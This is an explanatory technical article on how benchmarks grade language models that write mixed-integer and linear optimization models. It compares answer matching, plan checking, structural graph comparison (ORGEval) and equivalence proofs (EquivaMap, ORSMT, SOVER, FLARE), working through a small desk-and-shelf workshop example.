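Large instances cause a different problem because they can be hard to solve. Wang and colleagues sampled 75 instances from MIPLIB, a public library of mixed-integer programs. A solver took about an hour on each instance in the easy third and longer on those in the hard third. Nobody had yet solved the remaining third, so those instances had no known optimal value to use as a label.

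A slow formulation can also make a tractable problem impractical to solve. GPT-5.5's model for assigning departments took about 178 times as long to solve as the expert's. A grader with a time limit suited to the expert's model might therefore fail GPT-5.5's correct one. Some users would want it to fail, since a model that slow is of little use to them, but the score would not show whether the generator had misunderstood the problem or only written a slow model.

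Infeasible instances give the grader no value to compare. Benchmark designers can avoid them by choosing data that allow a solution, but this is harder if they want to test each model on several sets of data. When Wang and colleagues drew data at random, more than 60% of the models could not be evaluated by the solver because of infeasibility.

### Errors in the answer key

Correct models also fail when the reference value is wrong. Experts who reviewed benchmarks for Xiao and colleagues found faults in at least 26.4% of NL4OPT's problems and 16.0% of the 605 problems from Yang and colleagues, though not all of these faults were wrong answers.

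Li and Hai made a narrower, automated check. Each NL4OPT problem comes with an annotation that spells out the objective and constraints, and also has a published optimal value. Li and Hai solved the annotated model for 207 problems, once with fractions allowed and once with whole numbers only. In 18 cases (8.7%), neither result matched the published value, so either the annotation or the value must be wrong, though the check doesn't show which. In 71 of the other 189, only the whole-number result matched, so a generator that allowed fractions would fail even if the problem's text didn't clearly forbid them.

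*Solver-Informed RL* dealt with such errors by reviewing the test sets and correcting questions and answers, mainly in NL4OPT and IndustryOR. It doesn't give the number of corrections, which makes its comparisons harder to interpret. On NL4OPT it reports 96.3% for its own generator, 95.9% for DeepSeek-V3 and 94.7% for OptMATH's generator. The last two figures come from original or reproduced papers, so they may rest on uncorrected answers. The gaps are also much smaller than the 8.7% of problems on which Li and Hai found a conflict.

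Wrong labels matter more as generators improve. Suppose 9 of 100 labels are wrong, and a generator models 98 of the 100 problems correctly. It will be marked wrong on about 11 problems, and about 9 of those will be due to wrong labels. *TheoPhysEval* had a similar pattern, with several errors in the answer key and one real failure by the best system. A mismatch is then a good reason to recheck the key, but someone has to do that, so the method is no longer fully automatic.

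### Checking the returned plan

The easiest way to strengthen answer matching is to check the solver's plan against the limits stated in the problem. This requires no further solving, since the plan already exists. For the workshop, a short script would check that the numbers of desks and shelves are whole and satisfy the labour, paint and desk limits, then recompute the profit from the stated prices.

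If the plan passes and its recomputed profit equals a correct reference value, it is certainly an optimal plan, because it is feasible and earns the true maximum. This holds however faulty the model is. A workshop that needs a plan only for this month needs nothing more from the model.

The check catches some of the errors that answer matching misses:

| Error | Plan the solver returns | Result of the check |
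|---|---|---|
| Labour misread as 5, and a false setup cost of 2 | 3 desks, 2 shelves | Caught: the plan needs 5 units of labour, and really earns 13 |
| Paint constraint left out | 3 desks, 1 shelf | Missed |
| Fractions allowed | 3 desks, 1 shelf | Missed |
| "Exactly 4" units of labour instead of "at most 4" | 3 desks, 1 shelf | Missed |

When several plans tie for the best profit, the check catches a missing constraint only if the solver happens to return a plan that breaks it.

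The check would probably not have helped much with the four wrong models that Wu and colleagues found among matching answers. In at least three of them (the boxes, the chairs and the network route), the best plan met the real requirements.

The check also needs more than a number as its label. Someone must write the problem's constraints as a script, and a language model that left the paint constraint out of its mathematical model might leave it out of the script too. The script must also specify which variable stands for desks. Zhai and colleagues use a language model to match the variables of two models, then put the plan into the reference model and test whether it is feasible and has the best value.

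Problems outside a benchmark usually have no reference value, but the workshop can still check that each month's plan is feasible. If the paint delivery falls to 5 units, the model without the paint constraint will still return 3 desks and 1 shelf. That plan needs 6 units, so the script will reject it before anyone starts work. A model that is too strict is harder to notice. If the generator misreads the desk limit as 2, the solver returns 2 desks and 2 shelves, which is feasible and earns 10. The workshop could have earned 11, but it can't tell that from the plan.

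## Comparing a model's structure with a reference

If the returned plan happens to obey the paint constraint, checking the plan can't reveal that the constraint is missing from the model. A grader with a correct formulation can instead compare the two models' variables, objectives and constraints. This requires someone to prepare a whole reference model rather than a single number, but the grader doesn't need to solve either model. The hard part is deciding when two models count as the same.

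### Matching line by line

The NL4OPT benchmark started out with this kind of scoring. Ramamonjison, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting Operations Research with Auto-Formulation of Optimization Models From Problem Descriptions*, built a tool that suggests a formulation one line at a time, and the user accepts, rejects or edits each line. To score the suggestions, they convert every model into a table. Each row is a declaration, meaning the objective or one constraint. Every objective becomes a minimization, and every inequality becomes an "at most". The workshop's table is:

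| | Variable 0 (desks) | Variable 1 (shelves) | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | −3 | −2 | |
| Labour | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Paint | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Desk limit | 1 | 0 | 3 |

A generated row matches if the reference has a row with the same numbers. Over a set of problems, the score is:

accuracy = 1 − Σ min(FPᵢ + FNᵢ, Dᵢ) / Σ Dᵢ

Here Dᵢ is the number of declarations in the reference for problem i, and FPᵢ is the number of generated rows without a match. FNᵢ is how many more rows the reference has than the generated model, or zero if it has no more, so a row with one wrong number counts as one error rather than two. The minimum keeps the penalty for a very bad answer from exceeding what the problem is worth.

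If a generator leaves out the paint constraint, its three rows all match and one reference row is unmatched, so it scores 1 − 1/4 = 75%. Unlike answer matching, this method detects the omission. Partial credit also makes sense for the original tool, because the user would need to add only one line.

But suppose a generator writes the correct model and lists shelves before desks. The labour row is still 1, 1, 4, but the objective becomes −2, −3, the paint row becomes 3, 1, 9 and the desk limit becomes 0, 1, 3. None of these three matches the reference, so the correct model scores 25%, much less than the model with a missing constraint.

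The organizers of NL4Opt, the 2022 competition that used this dataset, avoided the problem by giving entrants the order of the variables along with the text. The winning team scored 89.9%. A language model given only the text doesn't have this order. Reordering the constraints, which Zhai and colleagues also describe as a problem, shouldn't break the match under the organizers' definition, because a generated row counts as wrong only if it matches no row in the reference.

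Some other harmless changes do make the comparison fail. Writing the labour constraint as 2x + 2y ≤ 8 leaves the feasible plans unchanged but produces a row that matches none in the reference. The dataset also treats all its problems as linear programs, so the table has no place to record that a variable must be a whole number. An otherwise correct workshop model that allowed fractions of a desk would therefore score 100%.

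### Scoring variables and constraints separately

Refai and Ahmed (2025), in *Peering Inside the Black Box*, replace the single score with several. For constraints, they calculate:

- precision = correct constraints generated / all constraints generated
- recall = correct constraints generated / all constraints in the reference

They calculate the same two figures for the decision variables. Recall here measures how much of the reference a generator reproduces, not how many wrong models a check catches.

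One of their examples is a problem about assigning aircraft to routes at the lowest cost. A language model found the constraints on aircraft availability and passenger demand, but it missed the capacity constraint and the requirement that some variables be binary. It also added a non-negativity constraint that the reference didn't have. Its precision was therefore 2/3 and its recall 2/4, yet its optimal value was right. The low recall reveals this as another coincidental match in real output.

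Low precision is harder to interpret. On a knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, Llama 3.1 often added redundant constraints requiring the variables to be nonnegative. The model still gave the right answer, but precision fell to 0.66 under four of the six prompts. Adding y ≤ 3 to the workshop's model would also lower precision without changing the solution, because the paint constraint already rules out a fourth shelf. Adding y ≤ 0 would lower precision by the same amount, but it would rule out all shelves and cut the best profit to 9.

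Refai and Ahmed conclude that the solver's result depends mainly on constraint recall and correct numbers, and less on precision. They tested only four problems, so this is weak evidence for a general rule. The example with y ≤ 0 also shows that an extra constraint can greatly affect the result.

To measure how far off the numbers in a generated constraint are, they evaluate it and the corresponding reference constraint on the same 100 random sets of variable values, then compute the root mean squared difference. Suppose a generated constraint uses 2 units of paint per shelf instead of 3. The two paint expressions, x + 2y and x + 3y, then differ by y, the number of shelves. If the samples contain 0, 1, 2 and 3 shelves equally often, the error is √((0 + 1 + 4 + 9)/4), or about 1.87.

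All these scores depend on deciding which generated constraint corresponds to which reference constraint. This is easy for the workshop, but a model with thousands of constraints requires an automatic method that doesn't rely on names or order.

### Models as graphs

A graph is a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges), with no first or last node. Xing (2024) used graphs in *Towards Human-aligned Evaluation for Linear Programming Word Problems* because existing scores did not match human judgment and often failed to reflect that two answers were mathematically equivalent. Xing proposed graph edit distance, which measures how much one graph must change to become the other.

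ORGEval, the system by Wang and colleagues, gives a yes-or-no verdict instead. It draws a model as a graph with two kinds of node. Each variable's node carries its coefficient in the objective and whether it must be a whole number. Each constraint's node carries its limit and its sign (≤, ≥ or =). An edge joins a variable to a constraint if the variable appears in it, and the edge carries the coefficient. With the objective written as a minimization, the workshop's graph is:

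```
                           labour (<= 4)
                           1 /      \ 1
desk limit (<= 3) --1-- desks        shelves
                     (-3, whole)   (-2, whole)
                           1 \      / 3
                           paint (<= 9)
```

Renaming or reordering the variables doesn't change this graph. Leaving out the paint constraint removes a node and two edges, so the error is visible.

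Two graphs are isomorphic if some pairing of their nodes makes all the labels and edges agree. Wang and colleagues count two instances as equivalent exactly when their graphs are isomorphic. Trying every pairing takes too long for large graphs, and when they wrote in 2025, no known algorithm solved the general problem in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the graph. They therefore start with a fast test that is sometimes inconclusive.

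### Repeated colouring

The Weisfeiler-Lehman test, from 1968, gives every node a colour and then refines the colours until they settle. The version for optimization models works as follows:

1. Give each node a starting colour based on its own label, so that nodes with identical labels share a colour.
2. Give each node a new colour based on its old colour and those of its neighbours, weighted by the coefficients on the edges.
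3. Repeat the second step until no colour group splits any further. This takes at most about as many rounds as there are nodes.
4. Count how many nodes of each colour the two graphs have. If the counts differ, the graphs are not isomorphic.

In symbols, the new colour of constraint i is

hash(old colour of i, Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · hash′(old colour of variable j)),

where Aᵢⱼ is the coefficient of variable j in constraint i. A hash is a function that turns its input into a code, and the test assumes that different inputs get different codes. The rule for variables is the same, with the roles swapped.

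The five nodes in the workshop's graph have different labels, so they start with five different colours. Without the paint constraint there are only four, and the test detects the difference immediately. If the generator instead wrongly sets the paint needed for a shelf to 2 units, the starting colours match. In the next round, the paint node adds one share of the desks' code and two, rather than three, shares of the shelves' code, so it gets a different colour.

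The test also detects the other wrong versions of the workshop's model that return 11. Allowing fractions changes the labels of the variables, "exactly 4" changes the sign on the labour node, and misreading the labour as 5 units changes its limit. In that last version, the generator also subtracted a false setup cost of 2. If the setup cost were the only error, the test would not detect it, because a constant belongs to no variable or constraint and the graph Wang and colleagues define therefore leaves it out. Answer matching would detect it, since the profit would be 9 instead of 11.

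### When equal colours are not enough

If the colour counts differ, the models differ. Equal counts do not prove that the models are the same, because the test can fail to distinguish nodes in highly regular graphs.

Suppose there are six sites for kiosks around a lake, and the aim is to open as many kiosks as possible without using two neighbouring sites. The model has a yes-or-no variable for each site and six constraints, one for each neighbouring pair, requiring the two variables to add up to at most 1. The best plan uses every other site, for 3 kiosks. Now suppose a generator wrongly places the sites around two lakes, three at each. Every site then neighbours both of the others on its lake, so each lake can have only one kiosk, for a total of 2.

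In both graphs, the six variable nodes share a label, and each appears in two constraints. The six constraint nodes also share a label, and each contains two variables. The colours therefore never split, so both graphs end up with six nodes of one colour and six of another. The test can't distinguish the models, although answer matching would.

Wang and colleagues give a condition under which equal colour counts do prove that two graphs are isomorphic. They call an instance "symmetric decomposable" if, after setting aside every node with a unique colour, the remaining nodes can form groups that meet three requirements:

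- no two nodes in the same group share a colour
- every group has the same set of colours
- no edge joins one group to another

The workshop's graph meets this condition trivially, because every node has its own colour and there is nothing to group. A less trivial example from their paper is bin packing, here with three identical trucks and two items of different sizes. The trucks are interchangeable, so their nodes share colours. But each truck forms a group with four nodes: one variable for whether it is used, one for each item it might carry, and a capacity constraint. The trucks are linked only through the two constraints that require each item to travel on exactly one truck, and those constraints have unique colours.

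The proof first pairs nodes with unique colours. Then it pairs each group in one graph with any group in the other and matches the nodes inside by colour. It doesn't matter which groups are paired, because they are identical and have no edges between them. The coefficients must agree too, because a node has at most one neighbour of a given colour within its group and none in the other groups, so the weighted sum for that colour is the coefficient on a single edge.

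The kiosk graph fails the condition. It has only two colours, so a group could contain at most one variable and one constraint. But every constraint has edges to two variables, which would have to be in different groups. The truck graph would also fail if both items had the same size, because the two item variables on each truck would then share a colour.

ORGEval uses reference instances that satisfy the condition. It colours both graphs and rejects the generated model if the colour counts differ. If they agree, it checks the condition on the generated graph, accepts the model if the condition holds and rejects it otherwise. This second rejection is correct because a graph isomorphic to the reference would also satisfy the condition.

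Choosing the data at random makes suitable references easier to find. For example, if every kiosk site had a different expected revenue, every variable would have its own colour from the start. Wang and colleagues prove that a random instance satisfies the condition with probability 1 if each variable has at least one coefficient drawn independently from a continuous range. Every reference in their benchmark satisfied it.

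*Right Answers from Wrong Mathematical Models* also compares the models on five random data sets. This exposes errors that can go unnoticed when two numbers in the data are equal, such as reading the desk limit from where the desk's profit is stored. With random data, the two numbers will almost always differ, and so will the graphs.

### Speed, consistency and scores

ORGEval's speed depends on the size of a model and not on how hard it is to solve. Wang and colleagues timed it on their 75 MIPLIB instances:

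| Difficulty for solvers | Average number of variables and constraints | Average time for ORGEval |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,848 | 0.21 seconds |
| Hard | 10,463 | 3.83 seconds |
| Not yet solved | 17,050 | 32.07 seconds |

ORGEval also gave the same verdict on all five random data sets for every generated model, whereas comparing optimal values gave inconsistent verdicts for about 6% of the pairs that the solver could evaluate. The reason to trust ORGEval's acceptances is still the proof, because consistency alone isn't evidence of accuracy. A checker that rejected every model would also be consistent.

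Wang and colleagues built Bench4Opt to test generators this way. The benchmark keeps the data in a separate file, and the generator must write a program that reads the file and builds the model. Their paper gives the benchmark's size as both 209 instances and 394 problems. The published percentages fit 394 descriptions, two for each of 197 problems. One description is structured and lists the decision variables, the objective and the constraints in words. The other is a short, unstructured paragraph that leaves more of the modelling to the generator.

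| Language model | Structured | Unstructured | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.5% | 46.2% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60.4% | 49.2% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 58.4% | 43.7% | 51.0% |
| o3 | 55.8% | 40.1% | 48.0% |
| o1 | 52.8% | 41.6% | 47.2% |

Few of the failures were crashes. For DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4, only 2.3% of the programs failed to compile. *Certified Evaluation for LLMs in Optimization Modeling*, the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports the same best score, 54.82%, and states more explicitly that the guarantee covers only instances certified to satisfy the condition.

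The reasoning models, o1 and o3, scored lower than the others in the table. Wang and colleagues suggest that errors build up over a long chain of reasoning. Alternatively, these models may more often have chosen a correct formulation that differed from the reference. ORGEval rejects such formulations as well as wrong ones, so we can't tell the two explanations apart from the scores.

### Correct models that look different

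Suppose a generator writes the workshop's model correctly but adds the constraint y ≤ 3. The paint constraint, x + 3y ≤ 9, already implies this because x can't be negative. The added constraint doesn't rule out any further plans, but it adds a node to the graph, so ORGEval rejects the model.

Zhai and colleagues object that good modellers make changes like this all the time, such as adding auxiliary variables, rewriting constraints and including cutting planes. Cutting planes are constraints that exclude fractional plans without excluding any whole-number ones. In the example with two lakes and three kiosk sites at each, a solver that temporarily allows fractions, as most do during their search, can put half a kiosk at each site and reach a total of 3. Adding a constraint that each lake's three variables sum to at most 1 rules this out and lowers the total to 2, the true maximum. The solver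 then has less work, but a structural check would count the improved model as wrong.

GPT-5.5's and the expert's models for assigning departments to cities would also fail against each other, and so would the workshop's model and its dual. ORGEval's definition allows only the names and the order to change, so even doubling both sides of the labour constraint makes the model fail. In the full definition of the graph, a variable's node also holds its upper and lower bounds. The result therefore depends on whether the generator writes the desk limit as a constraint or as a bound, unless the grader first converts everything to one form.

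The methods' scores differ most for models that are correct but written differently from the reference. The table shows how each method would score five versions of the workshop's model. For precision and recall, the whole-number requirement counts as a fourth constraint.

| Version | Correct? | Answer matching | NL4OPT score | Constraint precision / recall | ORGEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelves listed before desks | Yes | Pass | 25% | 100% / 100% | Pass |
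| y ≤ 3 added | Yes | Pass | 75% | 80% / 100% | Fail |
| Profits in cents | Yes | Fail | 75% | 100% / 100% | Fail |
| Paint constraint left out | No | Pass | 75% | 100% / 75% | Fail |
| Fractions allowed | No | Pass | 100% | 100% / 75% | Fail |

An edit distance such as Xing's would penalize y ≤ 3 less severely, but it wouldn't necessarily separate harmless changes from harmful ones. If each node and edge counts as one change, adding y ≤ 3 takes two changes and leaving out the paint constraint takes three.

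Wang and colleagues accept that their definition is stricter than the usual one in operations research. They want a model to follow the text closely and to distinguish formulations by strength, which is how tightly they exclude fractional plans. Their example is adding a slack variable, which turns an inequality into an equation by measuring what is left over. The workshop's paint constraint would become x + 3y + s = 9, where s is the unused paint. They regard this as a different formulation because it changes the physical meaning given in the text, even though the optimal plan may stay the same.

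This reply works better for the structured descriptions, which specify the variables and constraints, so a generator that departs from them hasn't followed instructions. It is less convincing for the unstructured descriptions, which allow several formulations, including the reference. The slack variable isn't a very strong example either, since leftover paint is a physical quantity that the workshop might well want to know.

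Still, a generated model that passes this strict comparison with a correct reference is the same model apart from names and order, at least on the data tested. A model that fails may be correct but formulated differently, so the best score of 54.82% is a minimum for the share of correct models. Identifying the correct models among those rejected requires a test of whether two differently written models are equivalent.

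Deleting redundant constraints before comparing the graphs could reduce the false rejections. Zhang and colleagues' logic solver can find these constraints, so y ≤ 3 would be deleted. But a constraint can be redundant in one instance and not in another. If next month's paint delivery is 15 units, the paint constraint will allow up to 5 shelves, but y ≤ 3 will still allow only 3. The added constraint is harmless for any delivery only if the generator wrote it as a formula that limits the number of shelves to the paint in stock divided by the paint each shelf needs.

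## Proving that two models mean the same thing

ORGEval rejects the workshop's model both when a generator adds the harmless constraint y ≤ 3 and when it leaves out the paint constraint. To tell such changes apart, several research groups compare which plans two models allow and how the models rank those plans, rather than how the models are written.

### The same plans in the same order

Zhang and colleagues, who developed ORSMT, count two models as equivalent if they allow the same plans and rank them in the same order. In symbols, models A and B are equivalent when

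(F_A, ≻_A) = (F_B, ≻_B),

where F_A is the set of plans that A allows, and p ≻_A q means that plan p has a strictly better objective value in A than plan q. Equivalent models have the same best plans, because a best plan is just an allowed plan that no other allowed plan beats.

Many correct models that fail a structural comparison pass under this definition. Stating profits in cents doesn't change the order of the plans. A false setup cost doesn't either, so ORSMT checks the values separately. Cutting planes make no difference, since they exclude only fractional plans. Auxiliary variables don't count as part of a plan. If a generator writes the paint constraint as x + 3y + s = 9, the model allows a plan for x and y whenever some nonnegative s makes the equation true, which happens exactly when the plan uses at most 9 units of paint.

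### Looser definitions

Requiring both models to allow the same plans can be too strict. *RPX* (2026), a paper on certifying models that AI agents have rewritten, gives an example. A company can send 0, 1 or 2 units along two consecutive links. Opening the first link costs 1, opening the second costs 2, and each unit earns 2. The original model has a yes-or-no variable for each link, and an agent replaces them with one variable that opens both links for 3. The new model excludes plans that open only one link, but those plans are useless because a shipment needs both. The best plan is still to open both links and send 2 units, for a profit of 1.

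Some definitions therefore consider only optimal plans. The survey *Distance Geometry and Data Science* (2019) calls a reformulation exact if its optimal plans are easy to map back to those of the original problem. Zhai and colleagues apply a similar idea to a single instance, calling model B equivalent to model A if a fast procedure turns every optimal plan of B into an optimal plan of A. The procedure has to be fast because a slow one could ignore B's plan and solve A from scratch. This definition allows both the single link variable and symmetry-breaking constraints, which remove interchangeable plans. With three identical trucks, for example, a modeller might require truck 1 to carry at least as much as truck 2.

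Robbins, Lawless and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, want a guarantee that covers every set of data, since people reuse models. Their definition requires four rules:

- one that converts A's data into data for B
- one that turns every feasible plan of A into a feasible plan of B
- one that turns every feasible plan of B back into a feasible plan of A, and is fast to compute
- one that turns A's objective values into B's and keeps larger values larger

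The objective values of the converted plans must follow the last rule in both directions. An optimal plan of B then always converts into an optimal plan of A, because if A had a better plan, converting it would give B a better plan too. A proof therefore never has to show directly that a particular plan is optimal, so the proof is easier to automate.

This definition rejects the model with one link variable. Plans in the original model yield five different profits, from 1 down to −3. Plans in the new model yield only four, because none loses exactly 2, so no rule can pair the values. Robbins and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may reject a model that removes only non-optimal plans.

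| Change to a correct model | Same plans and ranking | Optimal plans convert back | All plans convert both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting plane added | Equivalent | Equivalent | Equivalent |
| Auxiliary variable added | Equivalent | Equivalent | Equivalent |
| Objective multiplied by 100 | Equivalent | Equivalent | Equivalent |
| Interchangeable plans removed | Different | Equivalent | Equivalent |
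| Useless plans removed | Different | Equivalent | Usually different |
| Workshop's paint constraint left out | Different | Equivalent | Equivalent with the original data, but not with all data |

The last row needs explaining. Without the paint constraint, the workshop's model allows two impossible plans, 1 desk with 3 shelves, which earns 9, and 4 shelves alone, which earn 8. Two feasible plans earn the same amounts, since 3 desks alone earn 9 and 2 desks with 1 shelf earn 8. A rule could convert the impossible plans into these and leave the others unchanged, so the faulty model would count as equivalent on this instance. If the paint stock falls to 5 units, however, the right model's plans have 7 different profits and the faulty model's have 11, so no rule can pair them. Robbins and colleagues intend their definition for harder problems, but the example shows why the conditions need to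 hold for every instance.

Requiring two models to allow the same plans and rank them the same way seems best for testing whether a generator understood a problem. A missing constraint changes which plans are allowed, and comparing only optimal plans can miss that change. However, under the stricter definition, a generator also fails if it deliberately leaves out useless plans.

### EquivaMap: converting one optimal plan

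EquivaMap, the system from Zhai and colleagues, compares a generated model with a reference in four steps:

1. A language model reads a description of each variable, including the constraints it appears in, and proposes a linear formula for each reference variable in terms of the generated model's variables.
2. A solver finds an optimal plan for the generated model.
3. The formulas convert this plan into the reference model's variables.
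4. A program checks that the converted plan is feasible in the reference model and achieves its optimal value.

For example, if one model measures time in hours and the other in minutes, the formula multiplies or divides by 60. The system makes three attempts and accepts the generated model if any passes.

To test EquivaMap, Zhai and colleagues built a dataset called EquivaFormulation by altering models from NLP4LP. Only some of the changes preserve the problem. They also shuffled the order of the variables and constraints, renamed the variables and reworded their descriptions, so that the language model couldn't match variables by position or name. With GPT-4 proposing the formulas, EquivaMap classified every pair correctly. The table gives the accuracy for five of the nine types of change.

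| Change | Equivalent? | Comparing optimal values | Asking a language model directly | EquivaMap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack variables added | Yes | 100% | 36.1% | 100% |
| Valid inequalities added | Yes | 100% | 3.3% | 100% |
| Units or scales changed | Yes | 0% | 69.9% | 100% |
| Binding constraints deleted | No | 100% | 93.6% | 100% |
| Unrelated problems, each with an objective of 0 | No | 0% | 100% | 100% |

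Later tests have been less favourable. When Bhattacharyya and Baranwal ran the released code with several newer language models, it classified 1,935 of 2,178 pairs correctly, or 88.8%. Most of the errors involved inaccurate, incomplete or ambiguous formulas.

The dataset also doesn't test for the most common kind of coincidental match. According to Zhai and colleagues, the deleted constraints were all binding at the optimum, and comparing optimal values caught every deletion. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal describe the same constraints as inactive, but that is hard to reconcile with the perfect detection rate.

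EquivaMap can accept a faulty model when the missing constraint is slack. Suppose it compares the workshop model without the paint constraint to the correct model. The language model matches desks with desks and shelves with shelves, and the solver returns the plan (3, 1), meaning 3 desks and 1 shelf. The plan carries over unchanged and is also optimal in the correct model, so EquivaMap accepts the faulty one. Testing in the other direction doesn't help, because (3, 1) is also feasible and optimal without the paint constraint.

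Zhang and colleagues tested a similar method that matches the variables and then compares the two optimal plans. Of 562 pairs of models that ORSMT had proved different, this method detected 358, while comparing optimal values alone detected 313. The method also wrongly flagged 182 of 787 equivalent pairs as different, probably in part because several plans can tie for the best value.

### ORSMT: searching for a counterexample

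ORSMT searches all the plans that the models allow. It uses a logic solver, a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all hold at once and gives an example if they can. For models A and B, it asks three questions:

- Is there a plan that A allows and B forbids?
- Is there a plan that B allows and A forbids?
- Are there two plans, feasible in both models, that A and B rank differently?

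If all three answers are no and the models allow at least one plan, they are equivalent. ORSMT checks separately that a plan exists, because two infeasible models also allow the same plans, namely none. If any answer is yes, the logic solver returns a counterexample.

Let A be the correct workshop model and B the one without the paint constraint. B allows every plan that A allows, so the search for a plan that only A allows finds nothing. For a plan that only B allows, the logic solver looks for whole numbers x and y, zero or more, such that

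x + y ≤ 4, x ≤ 3 and x + 3y > 9.

The plan (0, 4) meets these conditions but needs too much paint, so anyone with the problem text can see that the paint constraint is missing.

The other wrong versions of the workshop's model that return 11 also have counterexamples:

| Error | Plan that only one model allows | Model that allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions allowed | 2.5 desks, 1.5 shelves | Wrong model |
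| "Exactly 4" units of labour | 1 desk, no shelves | Right model |
| Labour misread as 5, with a false setup cost | 3 desks, 2 shelves | Wrong model |

The question about ranking catches errors in the objective. In Bhattacharyya and Baranwal's workshop, for example, misreading the $30 profit on a bookshelf as $40 changes neither the allowed plans nor the best plan. But the correct model ranks 5 desks ($250) above 7 bookshelves ($210), while the faulty one values the bookshelves at $280 and ranks them higher.

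ORSMT can compare any two models of the kind it supports, but Zhang and colleagues mainly use it to compare a generator's written mathematics with its code, which requires no reference model. In one IndustryOR problem about making boats, planes, trains and trucks from wood and steel, the mathematics required at least as many planes as boats, while the code required the reverse. Both had the same best plan, 89 trains and nothing else, with the correct value of 623. ORSMT found that only the mathematics allowed making a single plane, and only the code allowed making one boat and one train. These counterexamples prove that the two models differ, but only the problem text can show which is right.

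### Coverage and speed

Zhang and colleagues tested ORSMT's speed on 3,034 problems from 12 benchmarks, using the generated program with the most constraints for each problem. With a limit of ten seconds per problem, ORSMT reached a decision for 94.6% of them, and the median time was 0.65 seconds.

| Number of constraints | Problems | Decided within ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 1,508 | 100% |
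| 5–24 | 946 | 99.6% |
| 25–99 | 345 | 99.4% |
| 100–999 | 87 | 82.8% |
| 1,000 or more | 14 | 28.6% |
| No usable program | 134 | 0% |

The overall rate is high mostly because the benchmark problems are small. About half had fewer than five constraints, and ORSMT decided only 4 of the 14 problems with at least 1,000.

Checking one constraint at a time can make larger models manageable. To test whether a model implies a constraint, ORSMT can first look for a plan that violates it while satisfying only some of the model's other constraints. If there is no such plan, the full model implies the constraint, because adding constraints can't create new plans. If ORSMT finds one, it must still check whether the plan satisfies the remaining constraints. This made the checks about 29 times faster on models with 1,000 to 10,000 constraints. But for models with at least a million constraints, searches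 of the full model settled none of the 20 claims tested.

ORSMT also requires that the constraints and objective be linear or convertible to linear form, and that the decision variables in the two models have matching names and types. Zhang and colleagues collected 18,204 outputs from six sizes of Qwen2.5, an open language model. ORSMT proved that the mathematics and code agreed in 7,867 cases and differed in 1,905. It gave no result for the other 46%, mainly because the mathematics or the code was missing or unusable.

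### SOVER: matching models with different variables

SOVER, from Bhattacharyya and Baranwal, also uses a logic solver to compare the allowed plans and their ranking, but it has a language model match the variables and data. The two models therefore don't need to use the same names, or even the same quantities. In one example, the task is to choose the sizes of two cylindrical water tanks with fixed heights. One model uses their volumes and the other their radii. The formula V = 3πr² connects the volume and radius of the tank that is 3 metres high.

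For linear and mixed-integer models, SOVER was correct on 2,173 of 2,178 EquivaFormulation pairs. Each pair took about 7 seconds on average, of which the logic solver used 0.03 seconds and the language model used almost all of the rest. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal left out the pairs with added valid inequalities, the change on which asking a language model directly did worst.

They also wrote 150 pairs of nonlinear models, and SOVER classified 149 correctly. The one error came from an incomplete match between the variables. For these models, SOVER uses a different logic solver that works to a numerical tolerance, so its certificate establishes only that each model's best plans are very nearly the best in the other.

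SOVER can leave some data as symbols instead of fixed numbers, but it fixes the number of variables before checking, so it can't prove that two models agree for every number of products or trucks. Its guarantee also depends on how the two models' variables are matched. A wrong match can make it reject a correct model or prove a result about the wrong quantities.

### FLARE: proofs for every instance

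FLARE, from Robbins and colleagues, aims to prove that a new model is valid for every instance. An AI agent receives both models in mathematical notation and Python, along with the rule for converting the data. It translates these into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, then tries to find the other three rules and prove that they meet the definition. A final check confirms that the proof compiles, has no gaps and adds no new axioms.

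Robbins and colleagues built a benchmark called FormulationBench, with 109 formulations of 20 problems. Their main test uses 54 pairs of formulations, 42 valid and 12 invalid, with Anthropic's Opus 5 as the language model:

| Method | Valid pairs accepted | Invalid pairs rejected | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing optimal values | 40 of 42 | 5 of 12 | 2.1 seconds | Not given |
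| EquivaMap | 37 of 42 | 7 of 12 | 6.1 seconds | $0.03 |
| FLARE | 42 of 42 | 12 of 12 | 411 seconds | $1.18 |
| FLARE-NL | 42 of 42 | 12 of 12 | 13.9 seconds | $0.05 |

In FLARE-NL, the language model receives the definition and gives a verdict without a Lean proof. This was just as accurate here and much cheaper to run, but it provides no certificate.

The benchmark includes models that work on the test data but not in general. One replaces a whole number with a fixed number of decimal digits, which works until the data require a number with more digits. EquivaFormulation labels this change equivalent because it tests one instance, while FormulationBench labels it invalid.

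Another example comes from EvoCut, a system in which a language model proposes constraints to make solving faster. One proposed constraint, for the problem of finding the shortest tour through a set of cities, forbids any triangle that includes the first city. With four or more cities, this excludes no complete tour. With three cities, the only possible tour is a triangle, so the constraint makes the problem infeasible. EvoCut had tested its constraints only on a small set of instances, and Robbins and colleagues found that five of the 43 it proposed were invalid for some instances. The three invalid constraints for the tour problem fail only with two or three cities, which hardly matters in practice, but the two for a tiling problem rule out legitimate layouts.

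If FLARE finds no proof, the models may still be equivalent. With DeepSeek V4 Pro in place of Opus 5, it failed to prove equivalence for 11 of the 42 valid pairs, and 8 of those attempts ran out of time. FLARE accepted no invalid pairs with any of the three language models tested.

FLARE's certificates also depend on accurate translations into Lean. A doctoral student in operations research checked all 109 formulations in the benchmark line by line and found no translation errors. Robbins and colleagues had a language model review the translations that FLARE produced during the main test, and had people check a selection of them.

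### Requirements missing from both models

All of these methods compare formal models, so they cannot detect a requirement that is missing from both. In the workshop example, a generator might leave the paint constraint out of both its mathematics and its code. ORSMT would then prove that they match, and the answer would still be 11. If the reference model also lacked the constraint, EquivaMap, SOVER and FLARE could all accept the faulty model.

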